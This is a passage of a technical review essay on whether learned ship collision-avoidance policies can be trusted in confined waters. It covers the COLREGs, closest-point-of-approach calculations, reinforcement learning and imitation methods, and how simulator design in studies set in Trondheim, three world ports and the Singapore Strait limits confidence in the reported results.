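# Whether learned ship collision avoidance can be trusted in confined waters, and how far simulators limit that trust

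## Confined waters, learned policies and what a simulator contains

Ship collision avoidance means choosing a course and speed that keep a ship clear of other vessels, land, and water too shallow for its hull. On most ships an officer makes that choice using radar, charts, radio and the view from the bridge, under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (the COLREGs). Engineers have worked on automating this for decades, mostly with explicit geometry and hand-written rules. A newer approach uses a learned policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what a ship observes to a steering or speed command. Developers train the policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator, or by imitating recorded voyages. Nearly all the evidence on how well such policies avoid collisions also comes from simulators.

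Confined waters are ports, anchorages, channels, rivers, straits and fjords, where land, depth or traffic limits how a ship can manoeuvre. According to *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026), these waters overlap heavily with the congested waters where most maritime accidents happen. The own ship is the ship the policy controls, and a target ship is any other ship it must avoid.

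### Room, depth and other people

A large ship brakes by reversing its propeller, and it slows gradually. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, simulate one type of vessel that is 304.8 m long and has a maximum acceleration of 0.0127 m/s². If the same limit applies to slowing, that ship needs about 980 m and six and a half minutes to stop from 5 m/s, a little under 10 knots. It rarely has to stop in the open sea because it can turn early to keep clear of other ships, but the same turn in a channel may run it aground.

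In confined waters, grounding is a second hazard, and a manoeuvre that avoids a collision can run the ship aground. Patil and colleagues consider grounding underexplored compared with collision avoidance. Their planner, which has no learned part, treats shoals as fixed obstacles alongside the moving ships and sets the speed to zero when no velocity satisfies every constraint. That is a sensible last resort for a small boat in open water, but a 300 m ship needs about a kilometre to stop, which is risky in a fairway with a current running and another ship astern. Shallow water also changes the forces on the hull, and therefore how the ship responds to its rudder.

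Much of what ships do in these places depends on people and arrangements that a track on a chart does not show. A pilot, a mariner with local knowledge, boards to guide the ship in. *JAXNAVISIM* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) describes pilots in the Singapore Strait working slowly between closely anchored ships, each swinging around its anchor inside a circle where no other ship may anchor. Tugs push and pull a large ship whose rudder has little effect at low speed, so its motion no longer depends only on its own engine and helm. Vessel traffic services on shore watch the area and advise or direct the ships. Two bridge crews may also agree by radio to pass each other in a way that nobody could predict from their ships' positions and speeds.

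### The COLREGs and what they leave open

The COLREGs date from 1972. NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* contains their full text alongside the American inland version. Lercher and colleagues point out that a 2026 international safety code for autonomous ships requires those ships to follow the COLREGs too.

Rules 2 and 8 set the general standard. Rule 2 holds a crew to the ordinary practice of seamen and lets it depart from the other rules where immediate danger makes that necessary. Rule 8 calls for early and positive action that is consistent with good seamanship and large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar. Under Rule 8, a change of course alone may be the most effective action, but only if there is enough sea room. Otherwise a ship has to slow, stop or reverse.

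Rules 13 to 17 deal with encounters between two ships:

- Rule 13: an overtaking ship, one that comes up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam, keeps clear.
- Rule 14: two power-driven ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard and pass port to port.
- Rule 15: when two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way and, if it can, avoids passing ahead.
- Rule 16: the give-way ship acts early and substantially.
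- Rule 17: the other ship stands on, meaning that it holds course and speed. It may act once the give-way ship is plainly failing to, and must act when the give-way ship alone can no longer prevent a collision.

Rules 9 and 10 cover confined waters. Under Rule 9, a ship in a narrow channel keeps as near to the starboard edge as is safe and practicable. Vessels under 20 m, sailing vessels and fishing vessels must not impede a ship that can navigate safely only inside the channel, and no vessel may cross the channel if doing so impedes such a ship. Rule 10 governs traffic separation schemes, which are one-way lanes marked on the chart. A ship follows the flow in its lane, joins or leaves at a small angle, and crosses as nearly as it can at right angles. The International Maritime Organization's summary, *COLREG*, credits these schemes with a fall in collisions in the Strait of Dover from 60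 in 1956–1960 to 16 twenty years later. A before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of the schemes from that of other changes, but collisions rose sharply over the same years in areas without schemes.

Local law can reverse the default rules. Rule 1 lets authorities make special rules for harbours and rivers. Under the American inland rules, for example, a ship heading downstream with the current on the Mississippi and some other waters has right of way over one heading upstream, and proposes how and where they will pass. The inland head-on rule begins with "unless otherwise agreed", so two ships can agree to pass differently.

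Several key terms in the COLREGs also lack numerical definitions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) gives "safe distance" as an example, and cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) lists translating the rules into algorithms as a continuing challenge. Developers have to choose the missing values themselves. Rule 14, for example, covers "nearly reciprocal" courses, for which *Staying on Spec* (2026), a paper on software that monitors ships' behaviour in real time, uses a sector of 10° either side of the bow. That is workable at sea, but on a river bend two ships about to meet head-on may see each other well off the bow, as if they were crossing.

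With a third ship, the rules can conflict even when their wording is clear. Suppose ship A, which has a deep draught, is heading north along the eastern edge of a dredged channel, as Rule 9 requires. Ship B is overtaking on A's port side, and ship C comes out of a side basin to the east and starts to cross. A should hold its course and speed for B, but it must give way to C, which is on its starboard side, normally by turning to starboard. Lercher and colleagues open their paper with this conflict in open water, and the channel makes it worse. A turn to starboard would take A toward the bank, and a turn to port would take it across B's bow. Slowing would keep A in deep water but break its duty toward B. If A holds its course and speed, it relies on C to avoid a collision. Under Rule 9, C should not be crossing there at all, but A cannot simply claim priority, because Rule 8 leaves a ship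 in A's position fully bound by the encounter rules once there is a risk of collision. Rule 2 permits A to break a rule but does not specify which one.

Lercher and colleagues' proposed planner, which is also not learned, ranks collision avoidance first. It does not rank the duties to give way and to stand on against each other, because the COLREGs do not. In their open-water simulation of the conflict, the chosen solution met every give-way duty and broke two stand-on duties. Their audit showed that changing any single ship's plan to restore one of those two would have worsened either a collision score or a give-way score. Many existing systems always put giving way above standing on, which may well be good seamanship but is the programmer's choice.

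### The closest point of approach

Software needs a number for "risk of collision". The usual pair is the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance between two ships during an encounter, and the time to it (TCPA). Both have simple formulas if the two ships keep constant velocities. Write p for the position of C minus the position of A, and v for the velocity of A minus the velocity of C. After t seconds the distance between them is

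d(t) = |p − t·v|

Its square is |p|² − 2t(p·v) + t²|v|², a parabola in t, and the lowest point of the parabola gives

TCPA = (p·v) / |v|²

CPA = |p − TCPA·v|

A negative TCPA means that the ships are already moving apart. If v is zero, the distance never changes and there is no TCPA.

Suppose that in the channel A steers north at 4 m/s and C steers west at 3 m/s. C starts 1,200 m east and 1,700 m north of A. Then p = (1200, 1700) and v = (3, 4), so p·v = 10,400 and |v|² = 25. The TCPA is 416 seconds, just under seven minutes. At that moment C is 48 m west and 36 m north of A, so the CPA is 60 m.

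The formula treats ships as points, so if A is the 304.8 m vessel described above and C is 175 m long, a closest approach of 60 m means their hulls overlap and they collide. A also has less time to act than the TCPA suggests. It needs about 630 m to stop from 4 m/s, so it must begin stopping within about 225 seconds to halt with its bow short of C's track. Rule 7 similarly warns that although a steady compass bearing means risk, risk can exist even when the bearing changes, particularly near a very large vessel or a tow.

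Constant velocity is a weak assumption in confined waters because channels bend. If C's fairway turns north after 600 m and C turns with it, the closest approach becomes 600 m and comes fifteen minutes after the turn. An avoiding manoeuvre by A would then have been unnecessary and possibly dangerous. The assumption can also lead to a missed collision risk, when a ship on a seemingly harmless track turns into the own ship's path at the next buoy.

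The threshold for taking avoiding action matters as much as the forecast. The planner of Patil and colleagues begins to avoid a ship only when TCPA and CPA both fall below preset values, and values suited to the open sea would flag many of the ships in an anchorage. Pham and colleagues therefore count a collision only when the outlines of two hulls overlap, instead of using the fixed near-miss radius of 555 m from an earlier simulator, ShipNaviSim.

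### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning, the developer specifies an observation, an action, a reward and an episode, and the algorithm learns the steering rule. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set. The observation combines simulated charts, satellite positioning, radar and AIS (the Automatic Identification System, through which most large ships report their identity and movement by radio). The action is one of eighteen headings. The reward is positive for progress toward the destination and strongly negative for a collision or for leaving the permitted area. An episode is one simulated voyage, which ends at the destination, at a collision or at a step limit.

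At every step the policy receives an observation and outputs an action, and the simulator moves all the ships forward and returns a reward. The algorithm adjusts the weights of the network to raise the expected total

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Cui and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this, as did Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020), in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early study set in the Trondheim Fjord. PPO estimates the advantage of each action it tried, meaning how much better things went than the policy's average from the same situation. It then maximises the average of

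min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

Here ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip removes any gain from moving ρ outside a narrow band around 1, which limits how much one batch of simulated voyages can change the policy.

The reward is a single number that has to combine all the developer's priorities. Cui and colleagues list no reward term for the COLREGs. Nor do Pham and colleagues, who list terms for progress, clearance, arrival, collision and leaving the region. A policy can score well on either reward and still cross ahead of a ship it should give way to. Adding a penalty for each rule helps, but in an encounter like the one between A, B and C, the relative size of the penalties then determines which rule the ship breaks. Lercher and colleagues object to such weighted sums because changing one weight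 can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict or audit.

Imitation needs no reward, because the developer fits the policy to recorded voyages so that its action in each recorded situation is close to what the ship did next. For Pham and colleagues, an action is the change in position and heading over ten seconds, the starting point is the ship's first recorded state in the region, and the goal is the place where it anchored or left. Imitation is attractive in confined waters because the tracks already reflect local practice. However, small errors compound, since each takes the ship further from the recorded situations, where the policy has less data to draw on. Comparing predicted with recorded positions misses this problem; detecting it requires a closed-loop test, in which each action changes the situation the policy faces next. Tracks also omit the reasons for actions, so a ship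 that passed on the "wrong" side after a radio call looks the same as one that broke the rule.

The records come from AIS reports, which give a ship's time, position, speed and course over ground, heading and a status such as "at anchor". Separate messages give the ship's type, length and beam. Ships transmit at irregular intervals of seconds to minutes. In the dataset of Pham and colleagues, the reports are about three minutes apart, and straight-line interpolation fills in the ten-second steps between them. A ship at 5 m/s covers 900 m in three minutes, so a short avoiding turn may not appear in the record.

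Vessels that do not transmit AIS are missing from the record. Large ships must carry the system, but many small fishing boats, yachts and harbour craft need not. These are largely the vessels that Rule 9 requires not to impede a ship in a channel, though some still will. Radar fills only part of the gap because it may not detect small vessels at an adequate range, a limitation recognised in Rule 6. If a policy is trained and tested on AIS data alone, these boats are absent from both stages, and its collision rate cannot include collisions with them.

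### Four parts of a simulator

Training adapts a policy to the simulator that produces its rewards, so the policy is not penalized for ignoring a hazard the simulator leaves out. A simulator can be divided into own-ship motion, other traffic, sensors and geography, and the three used to train the learned policies above differ in all four.

| | Meyer and colleagues | Pham and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
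|---|---|---|---|
| Own-ship motion | Forces on a 1:70 scale model in calm water | Change of position and heading every 10 s, within loose limits; other models available | Choice of three models, from full forces to simple kinematics |
| Other traffic | Ships from AIS data | Recorded ships, or ships under the policy | Ships as circles, from AIS or radar data |
| Sensors | Rangefinders | States of the 10 nearest ships within 1 nautical mile | Simulated chart, satellite positioning, AIS and radar |
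| Geography | Terrain model of the Trondheim Fjord | Eight regions of the Singapore Strait | Coastlines and breakwaters as lines |

Simulators model the own ship's motion in varying detail. The most detailed model that Cui and colleagues offer computes forward, sideways and turning motion from hull, propeller and rudder forces. Another, the Nomoto model, needs less computation. In its simplest form, it relates the rate of turn r to the rudder angle δ through two constants, T and K: T·(dr/dt) + r = K·δ. By default, Pham and colleagues' simulator does not limit acceleration. Meyer and colleagues took their ship's dynamics from a replica 1.255 m long and weighing 23.8 kg, arguing that the equations keep the same form for a full-sized ship and only the parameters change.

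The simplest simulated traffic moves in straight lines. In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022), the target ships hold course and speed throughout and the own ship always has to give way, so the policy gets no practice with a ship that neglects its duty. Replayed traffic follows recorded tracks whatever the own ship does, while reactive traffic responds to it.

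A simulator can also supply cleaner information than a bridge crew ever has. Patil and colleagues allow for this in their planner by enlarging the set of forbidden velocities to cover bounded errors in a target's position and speed. None of the sensor inputs in the table includes radio conversations, so none of the three policies receives any information about what two pilots have agreed by radio.

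Simulators that include geography usually omit water depth, but a deep-draught ship runs aground well before it reaches the coastline. Patil and colleagues do include shoals, but they cover each one with circles that also take in some navigable water along the edges, and a narrow channel has little to spare.

Simulator fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the features of reality that affect the result being measured. It can only be judged for each part of the simulator separately, and for a stated purpose. The Singapore simulator uses hull outlines and real anchor positions, so it is well suited to counting contacts among anchored ships. But a collision-free run there under the default motion model is not evidence that a loaded tanker could have slowed in time. A test of stopping before a lock gate needs an accurate model of the ship's own motion, though the other traffic could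 move in straight lines. A test of merging into a busy lane can use a rough model of the hull if the other ships react roughly as real crews do.

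## Policies moved to a new coastline, from Trondheim Fjord to Rotterdam

Geography is the easiest of a simulator's four parts to change between training and testing. A developer can keep the hull model, the sensors and the trained policy, and load a different chart. The policy's performance on the new chart then shows whether it learned something general about avoiding ships near land or overfitted to the coastlines used in training. Testing on later months of traffic in the same waters leaves the coastline unchanged, and a trial on a real vessel changes nearly everything at once, so neither isolates the effect of a new coastline.

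A research group in Trondheim ran this kind of test in 2020 and 2021. It trained policies among artificial obstacles, then tested them in a reconstruction of the nearby coast. The policies are now outdated, because they were small networks with no memory of earlier observations. But the group reported where they failed, and its explanation applies to any policy trained only where there is room to go around obstacles.

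### Practice among circles

Meyer and colleagues considered their terrain model of the fjord the most representative place to train, but decided against it because finding where 180 sensor beams meet a real shoreline, at every step of every episode, took too much computing. Their training scenes instead contain circles in place of land, and target ships that cross in straight lines. *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms’ Ability to Safely Navigate Challenging Waters* (Larsen, Teigen and colleagues, 2021) describes the group's standard scene as a curved path between two points 8 km apart, with 11 circles scattered on and around it and 17 moving ships of random size, speed and heading.

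At each step the policy receives 33 numbers. Six describe the own ship: its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, its distance from the planned path, and two heading errors relative to a point 3 km further along. The other 27 describe the surroundings and come from 180 simulated rangefinders that reach 1.5 km in all directions. Training stalled when the policy received every reading, and using fewer sensors left too many gaps. Meyer and colleagues therefore grouped the beams into nine sectors, narrowest toward the bow, and reduced each sector to one distance.

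Feasibility pooling reduces the distance readings in each sector to a single value. It works outward from the nearest reading and stops at the first distance where no opening is wider than the hull. If there is a wide enough opening at every distance, the sector counts as clear. Simply taking the nearest reading would close off gaps that a ship could pass through, and taking the farthest would hide a rock dead ahead. Each sector also has two numbers for the velocity of its nearest moving ship, which the simulator supplies without error.

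The policy sets propeller thrust and turning moment. Its reward for following the path is

(u/U · cos ψ + g) × (exp(−k|e|) + g) − g²

where u is forward speed, U is top speed, ψ is the heading error, e is the distance from the path, and g and k are constants. The first bracket pays for moving quickly in the right direction and the second for staying close to the path. Without g, a ship lying still would earn the same whether it was on the path or a kilometre from it.

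Penalties for closeness to land and other ships counter the reward for path-following. The land penalty decays exponentially with distance, to about a third of its maximum at 100 m and a twentieth at 300 m, and readings near the bow weigh most. For ships, the designers set separate constants for port, starboard and astern, and for ships that are closing or drawing away, to move the policy toward complying with the COLREGs. As a ship approaches, the weight on path-following shrinks. A collision carries a penalty of 10,000.

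Meyer and colleagues also simplified the rules by treating every target ship as restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, because the own ship is much smaller than most of the traffic. Under Rule 18, the own ship then always gives way. The COLREGs give that status only to ships whose work limits their manoeuvring, such as dredgers and cable layers, not to ships that are merely large. The policy therefore gets no training in standing on or in distinguishing a large ship that will hold its course from one that is about to turn.

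### Three routes on the Norwegian coast

Each test area poses a different problem and combines terrain data at 10 m resolution with replayed traffic from late January and early February 2020.

- **Trondheim:** the own ship crosses the fjord from the city to the village of Vanvikan, about 12 km of mostly open water, through crossing traffic of larger ships.
- **Ørland-Agdenes:** it joins two-way traffic at the busy mouth of the fjord, with head-on and overtaking encounters.
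- **Froan:** it threads an archipelago of hundreds of small rocky islands off the coast, then enters a narrow strait where small, fast vessels come the other way.

In simple two-ship tests beforehand, the policy turned to starboard when it met a ship head-on and generally passed astern of crossing ships. When the other ship approached from more than 45° off the bow, the policy instead crossed ahead of it, which Rule 15 discourages, though Meyer and colleagues considered the margin good.

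On the reconstructed coast, the policy coped with land shapes it had never encountered. Meyer and colleagues show it completing all three routes and making recognisable COLREGs manoeuvres. But they present only plotted trajectories, without success or collision rates for any of the areas, so their evidence shows that the policy can complete the routes but not how often it does.

### No way around

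Froan is the only one of the three areas that is confined for most of its length. The policy could steer between the islands there when it was alone, but when it met a target ship in restricted water, it tended to turn away, look for another route to the goal and get lost.

Meyer and colleagues think the training scenes are the likely cause. The obstacles in those scenes are circles in open water, so if a ship blocks the passage on one side of a circle, the own ship can leave its path, go around the other side and rejoin the path later. This manoeuvre always works in training, so reinforcement learning would strengthen it. But a shoreline may continue for kilometres, and a detour around an island may end in a bay. In the strait, the own ship needs to slow down, keep to the starboard side and let the other vessel pass, which the training scenes never required.

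Meyer and colleagues note that in the successful Froan run they picture, the own ship met no target ship after it entered the narrow final section. The run is evidence of steering between rocks, but it does not include the kind of encounter that caused the failures.

Replayed traffic made the test harder than reality in one respect. Two crews meeting in a narrow strait would normally each move to starboard, but a recorded vessel keeps to its track even if the own ship is in the way. The policy might have avoided some of the failures if the other vessels had reacted to it. Even so, sailing off among the islands to look for another entrance is a poor response to a vessel that is holding its course.

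The ship's handling is unlikely to be the cause. The simulated hull is the small scale model, which in calm water can turn and stop in a tiny fraction of the space a cargo ship needs. A policy that runs out of options in Froan with that hull would have fewer with a larger one.

### What changed in 2021

The group revised the system twice the following year. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, kept the training scenes, the sensors and most of the reward, but replaced the penalty for nearby ships with a collision risk index:

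risk = max(0, 0.3·√(a·b) + 0.2·c + 0.3·d + 0.2·v)

The terms a and b score the CPA and the TCPA, while c scores the other ship's bearing and d its present distance, each from 0 to 1. The last term, v, is the share of the other ship's speed that points toward the own ship. It turns negative when the other ship is drawing away, which rewards passing astern. Because a and b are multiplied, a close pass far in the future or a distant pass soon adds little.

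After about 4,000 training episodes, the policy behaved correctly in all 100 repetitions of each of three two-ship tests, one head-on and one crossing from either side. The angles varied by only 5° either way and there was no land. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to more complex scenes. For the three coastal areas, they again show example trajectories without rates. In the Froan example, the policy finds its planned path impassable, takes a detour through the islands and arrives. One run is not enough to determine whether the new penalty made the policy reliable at finding detours or whether a detour happened to exist here.

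The index is also poorly suited to narrow water because the score a is at its maximum for any predicted pass closer than 320 m. In a strait narrower than that, passing ships always score the maximum however well they steer, so this part of the penalty does not favour a pass at 80 m over one at 20 m. The present-distance term still varies with distance, but only above eight ship lengths.

In the second revision, Larsen, Teigen and colleagues compared PPO, the learning algorithm used in the earlier work, with DDPG, TD3 and SAC. PPO learns only from its latest attempts, while the other three learn from a store of past experience. The group trained each algorithm for 1.5 million one-second steps and tested it over 100 episodes per environment.

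With the original style of reward, only PPO learned to complete paths with obstacles on them. The other three algorithms each averaged less than half the distance, but their collision scores were close to perfect because they had learned to stop. In the sampled runs, TD3 never left the starting point. Collision rates are therefore misleading without arrival rates, since a stationary ship would rank among the best.

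Larsen, Teigen and colleagues suspected that the reward penalised closeness too heavily, so they dropped that penalty, cut the collision penalty to 1,000 and kept a plain reward for progress. In the training scenes, the average progress of DDPG and TD3 rose from almost zero to 84% and 90%. But on the real coast, PPO did about as well as before in the two more open areas and considerably worse in Froan. In the Froan run that the group plotted, all four policies failed to find a way through the islands.

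They attribute the problem to the size of obstacles rather than their shape. The training circles have an average radius of 300 m, while some islands in Froan are only 30 to 50 m across. With a narrow hull and sectors 20° wide, feasibility pooling registers an obstacle 600 m across as soon as it comes within sensor range, because the obstacle fills a sector from about 1.7 km away. An island 40 m across leaves a passable gap on either side until the ship is roughly 115 m away, so the sector reads as clear until then. The reading then drops suddenly from 1.5 km to about 100 m. If the ship turns so that the island straddles two sectors, the island can disappear from the readings again, and a policy without memory acts as if it had never been there. Neighbouring beams are also about 52 m apart at the limit of their range, so a small island can sit between them undetected.

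The closeness penalty had hidden this weakness by pushing the policy to stay far from everything, including obstacles it detected late. Removing the penalty improved the training scores, and the flaw appeared only on a coast with small islands. More testing among the circular obstacles used in training would not have revealed it, because those obstacles are large and visible early.

The two explanations of Froan are compatible, but one concerns failures when a ship blocks the way and the other concerns failures among the islands themselves. Testing them separately would require one training run with small islands and another with long walls, and neither study includes such runs. Larsen, Teigen and colleagues also report that the 2020 COLREGs study achieved a 100% success rate in the three coastal areas, but Meyer and colleagues give no such figure, and their own account of Froan contradicts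 it.

All of this took place in calm water, and Larsen, Teigen and colleagues name the lack of wind, waves and current as a reason why their policies would probably not transfer even to the physical model boat in the same fjord. The group later added disturbances and a safety filter, a separate check that replaces a policy's action when a short forecast predicts a collision. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (Vaaler, Husa and colleagues, 2023), the filter looks for the smallest change to the policy's command that keeps the forecast positions a set distance from every observed obstacle. Such a filter is meant to prevent collisions with islands and ships, provided they are observed in time. Because it otherwise stays as close as it can to the policy's command, it does not help a ship that is lost among islands find its way out.

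### Los Angeles, Singapore, Rotterdam

In *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports*, Lin, Zhang and Yuen (August 2026) train one policy from the start in simulated versions of three real harbours, using a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks. The policy again learns by PPO, but it also has a recurrent layer, a form of memory that carries information from one step to the next. In principle, memory could help with obstacles that drop out of view, but the study does not test this.

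Several vessels run copies of the same policy at once, each using only its own observations. The other vessels are scripted to perform head-on, crossing, overtaking or parallel encounters in compliance with the COLREGs. Training moves to the next port once the policy succeeds in at least 80% of 100 evaluation episodes.

| Training stage | Vessels under the policy | Scripted vessels | Conditions | Success | Collisions |
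|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1 | 0, then 1 | Open water, few obstacles, no weather | 96.2% | 2.1% |
| Singapore (Pasir Panjang) | 2 | 2, then 4 | Narrow fairways, more obstacles, waves in the second step | 90.5% | 4.0% |
| Rotterdam | 4 or more | 4 or more | Channels and basins, dense obstacles, wind and waves | 85.6% | 6.3% |

Rotterdam is the last stage of training, as the first column shows, and not a held-out test in conditions new to the policy. The policy had practised in Rotterdam's channels, with Rotterdam's wind and waves, before Lin and colleagues measured it there. The three success rates therefore describe how well it performs in ports where it has trained, and do not show how it would perform in a fourth. Lin and colleagues also list a "generalization score", 85.2% for Rotterdam, but do not define it.

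Lin and colleagues vary the traffic density in Rotterdam, with 4, 6 or 12 vessels following the policy and an equal number following scripts. Success falls from 83.5% to 80.1% across these runs, and they present the densest case, with 24 vessels in all, as the test of generalization. It is unclear whether training included that density, because the curriculum specifies only "4+" vessels of each kind.

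The decline means that failures rise from 16.5% to 19.9% of episodes, about a fifth more. Its exact size is uncertain because it is smaller than the spread of 4 percentage points that Lin and colleagues attach to their main Rotterdam result. That result, a success rate of 85.6%, is higher than the rates at both ends of the density range, and the paper does not specify which vessel counts it covers. In Singapore, success also fell, from about 90% to 87.3%, and collisions increased when the number of scripted vessels went from two to four.

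If ships collided at the simulated rate of 6.3% of episodes, a port with a hundred ship movements a day would have about six collisions daily. The scenes are deliberately crowded, so the figure is not a forecast, but it is far above what a harbour could accept. Other algorithms collided more often in the same Rotterdam scenes. Plain PPO, without memory or curriculum, collided in 16.8% of episodes, SAC in 18.1% and DDPG in 34.5%.

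Two features of the set-up make the task easier than navigating port traffic. First, the scripted vessels follow the rules consistently and the others run the policy under test, so no vessel neglects its duty or follows an unfamiliar local habit. Second, the craft are small and nimble, and steer by varying thrust between left and right. Their minimum passing distance in Rotterdam averages 3.5 m, which may be reasonable for a harbour inspection drone but would be a near miss at best between two cargo ships. Ships that large would also have far fewer ways to pass each other in the narrow channels.

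In the published reward function, arrival adds 1 and a collision subtracts 1, while pointing at the destination can add up to 1 at every step of an episode that lasts around 110 steps. A collision therefore penalizes the policy mostly through the reward it can no longer collect. Lin and colleagues describe the COLREGs as hard constraints, but the rules are another term in the same sum, and progress toward the destination can outweigh them.

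A further experiment comes close to testing a policy on a new coastline. A policy trained only in Rotterdam and tested there had a success rate more than 20% lower than that of the policy trained in all three ports. Practice in Los Angeles and Singapore evidently helped with learning Rotterdam, but the experiment does not show whether it could replace practice there. The existing simulator could be used to find out, by training a policy in the first two ports, freezing it and testing it in the third.

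## Learned policies among recorded traffic in the Singapore Strait

Lin and colleagues' scripted vessels lacked the lapses and local habits of real crews, which a simulator can include by replaying recorded traffic. Pham and colleagues built such a simulator, JaxNaviSim, for the Singapore Strait, using about 141 million AIS records from more than 30,000 vessels in 2024. It builds on ShipNaviSim, an earlier simulator by some of the same researchers that covered a single area of the strait. On a consumer graphics card, JaxNaviSim replays traffic about 170 times as fast as ShipNaviSim does on 32 processor cores, which matters for learning methods that need millions of practice steps.

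Four of the eight regions are groups of neighbouring anchorages (AEW, AESPA, AEPBC and AWW), two are stretches of the strait's one-way lanes, and two are intersections where ships join, leave or cross those lanes. Pham and colleagues train a separate policy for each region on that region's traffic from January to September and test it on traffic from October to December. The results therefore don't show how a policy would perform in a new port, or even in a nearby group of anchorages.

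### From a recorded passage to an episode

An episode begins when a recorded ship enters a region. In an anchorage, it ends when the ship comes to a sustained stop or leaves. The policy must take the ship from its recorded start to its recorded end point among replayed traffic. It observes the goal, as well as its own ship and that ship's nearest neighbours at the current and previous steps.

To succeed, the own ship must come within 100 m of the goal, or 200 m in the lanes and intersections, by the time the recorded passage ended plus a grace period of up to 100 seconds. It does not have to stop there, so an "arrival" at an anchorage does not mean the ship anchored.

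In the anchorages, Pham and colleagues keep only passages by cargo ships and tankers that lasted 5 to 60 minutes, which leaves 62,043 episodes for training and 21,341 for testing. Most of these ships are under 100 m long. The researchers include ships that crossed an anchorage without stopping only if their path was at most 1.3 times the straight-line distance. This rule probably discards some passages in which a ship took a long detour to avoid another vessel, and those would be among the most useful for learning avoidance. The simulated scenes also leave out every vessel shorter than 30 m or of unknown length, so many tugs, pilot boats and other harbour craft are missing even if they transmitted AIS.

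For the collision check, each hull is a rectangle with rounded ends. The simulator takes a ship of length L and beam B, draws a line of length L − B along its heading, and counts everything within B/2 of that line as hull. The clearance between two ships is then

clearance = distance between the two lines − (B₁ + B₂)/2

and a clearance of zero or less at any step is a collision. Two ships with 32 m beams that lie side by side, with their centrelines 40 m apart, have 8 m of water between them. The check can miss a brief contact, because a ship at 5 m/s moves 50 m between steps. It covers contact with other ships only, so grounding does not count. A collision also has no physical effect: the own ship passes through the other hull and carries on toward its goal.

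### Most ships arrive, and many collide on the way

The main imitation method is flow matching. Its purpose is to handle situations in which recorded ships did different things. If half of them passed an anchored tanker to port and half to starboard, a policy fitted to the average would steer for the middle. Flow matching instead learns to turn random noise into one plausible course of action. Let z₁ be the next four recorded actions, z₀ a set of random numbers of the same size, and u a number between 0 and 1. The network v receives the observation o and a mixture of the two, and training adjusts it so that

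v(o, (1 − u)·z₀ + u·z₁, u) ≈ z₁ − z₀

The right-hand side is the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. In use, the policy draws new noise and moves it along the predicted direction in three steps. It carries out the resulting four actions, which cover 40 seconds, and then repeats the process.

| Anchorage group | Imitation: arrivals | Imitation: collisions | With safety filter: arrivals | With safety filter: collisions | Median closest clearance: recorded ships | Median closest clearance: imitation |
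|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEW | 89.4% | 20.4% | 89.6% | 1.1% | 119.8 m | 87.8 m |
| AESPA | 93.1% | 45.1% | 92.6% | 3.4% | 76.0 m | 8.5 m |
| AEPBC | 89.8% | 27.8% | 90.6% | 1.9% | 106.0 m | 56.0 m |
| AWW | 77.7% | 25.4% | 81.5% | 2.3% | 119.0 m | 79.9 m |

The policy in AESPA has the best arrival rate but by far the worst collision rate. AESPA is the most crowded of the four areas, with a median of 111 ships at rest at any time. The recorded ships passed through the same traffic without a collision, and half of them stayed at least 76 m from any other hull throughout. Half of the policy's passages came within 8.5 m of another hull or hit it.

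Tracking error helps to explain this. The paper reports an error of 23 m for imitation in AEW, against a typical clearance of 120 m, but its formula understates the deviation. It divides the square root of the summed squared deviations by the number of steps, so the result shrinks as an episode gets longer. For an AEW episode of median length, about 75 steps, a score of 23 m corresponds to a root-mean-square deviation of about 200 m. Some of that will be timing, since a ship that follows the recorded path 40 seconds early at 5 m/s is also 200 m off. But a sideways error of about 100 m is enough to reach the next anchored ship.

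#### More reward, hardly fewer collisions

Pham and colleagues then tried to improve on the imitation policy with reinforcement learning. ReinFlow starts from that policy and trains it further in the simulator, while QC-FQL learns only from the recorded passages, with rewards added afterwards. Across the four anchorage groups, ReinFlow raised arrivals by 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points and QC-FQL by 2.6 to 8.1, but their collision rates stayed within 1.4 points of the imitation policy's. Another method draws 16 proposals from the imitation policy and executes the one with the highest predicted reward. In AEW it reached 96.7% of goals but collided in 20.5% of episodes.

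The reward function is a likely reason. Before scaling and discounting, a ship gains 200 for arriving, loses 50 for leaving the region, and loses 20 for each ten-second step in contact with another hull. Since a collision does not end the episode, a ship that hits an anchored tanker for one step and then arrives keeps most of its reward. The recorded ships have no hull contacts in the test months. If the same is true of the training months, the methods that learn from records never encounter the collision penalty and can learn about danger only from a much smaller penalty for low clearance. All the reinforcement learning methods use the same reward weights, so the study does not show whether a heavier collision penalty would have helped.

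Plain PPO, with nothing to keep it close to the imitation policy, gave erratic results. Three AEW runs that differed only in random seed reached 88%, 12% and 1% of goals.

#### A good forecast can be a poor pilot

Researchers usually evaluate models of ship movement with an open-loop test, which scores a predicted track by its distance from the recorded one. Pham and colleagues had two published forecasting models, GLRP and TrAISformer, each predict a whole track at the start of the episode, then sailed the ship along it.

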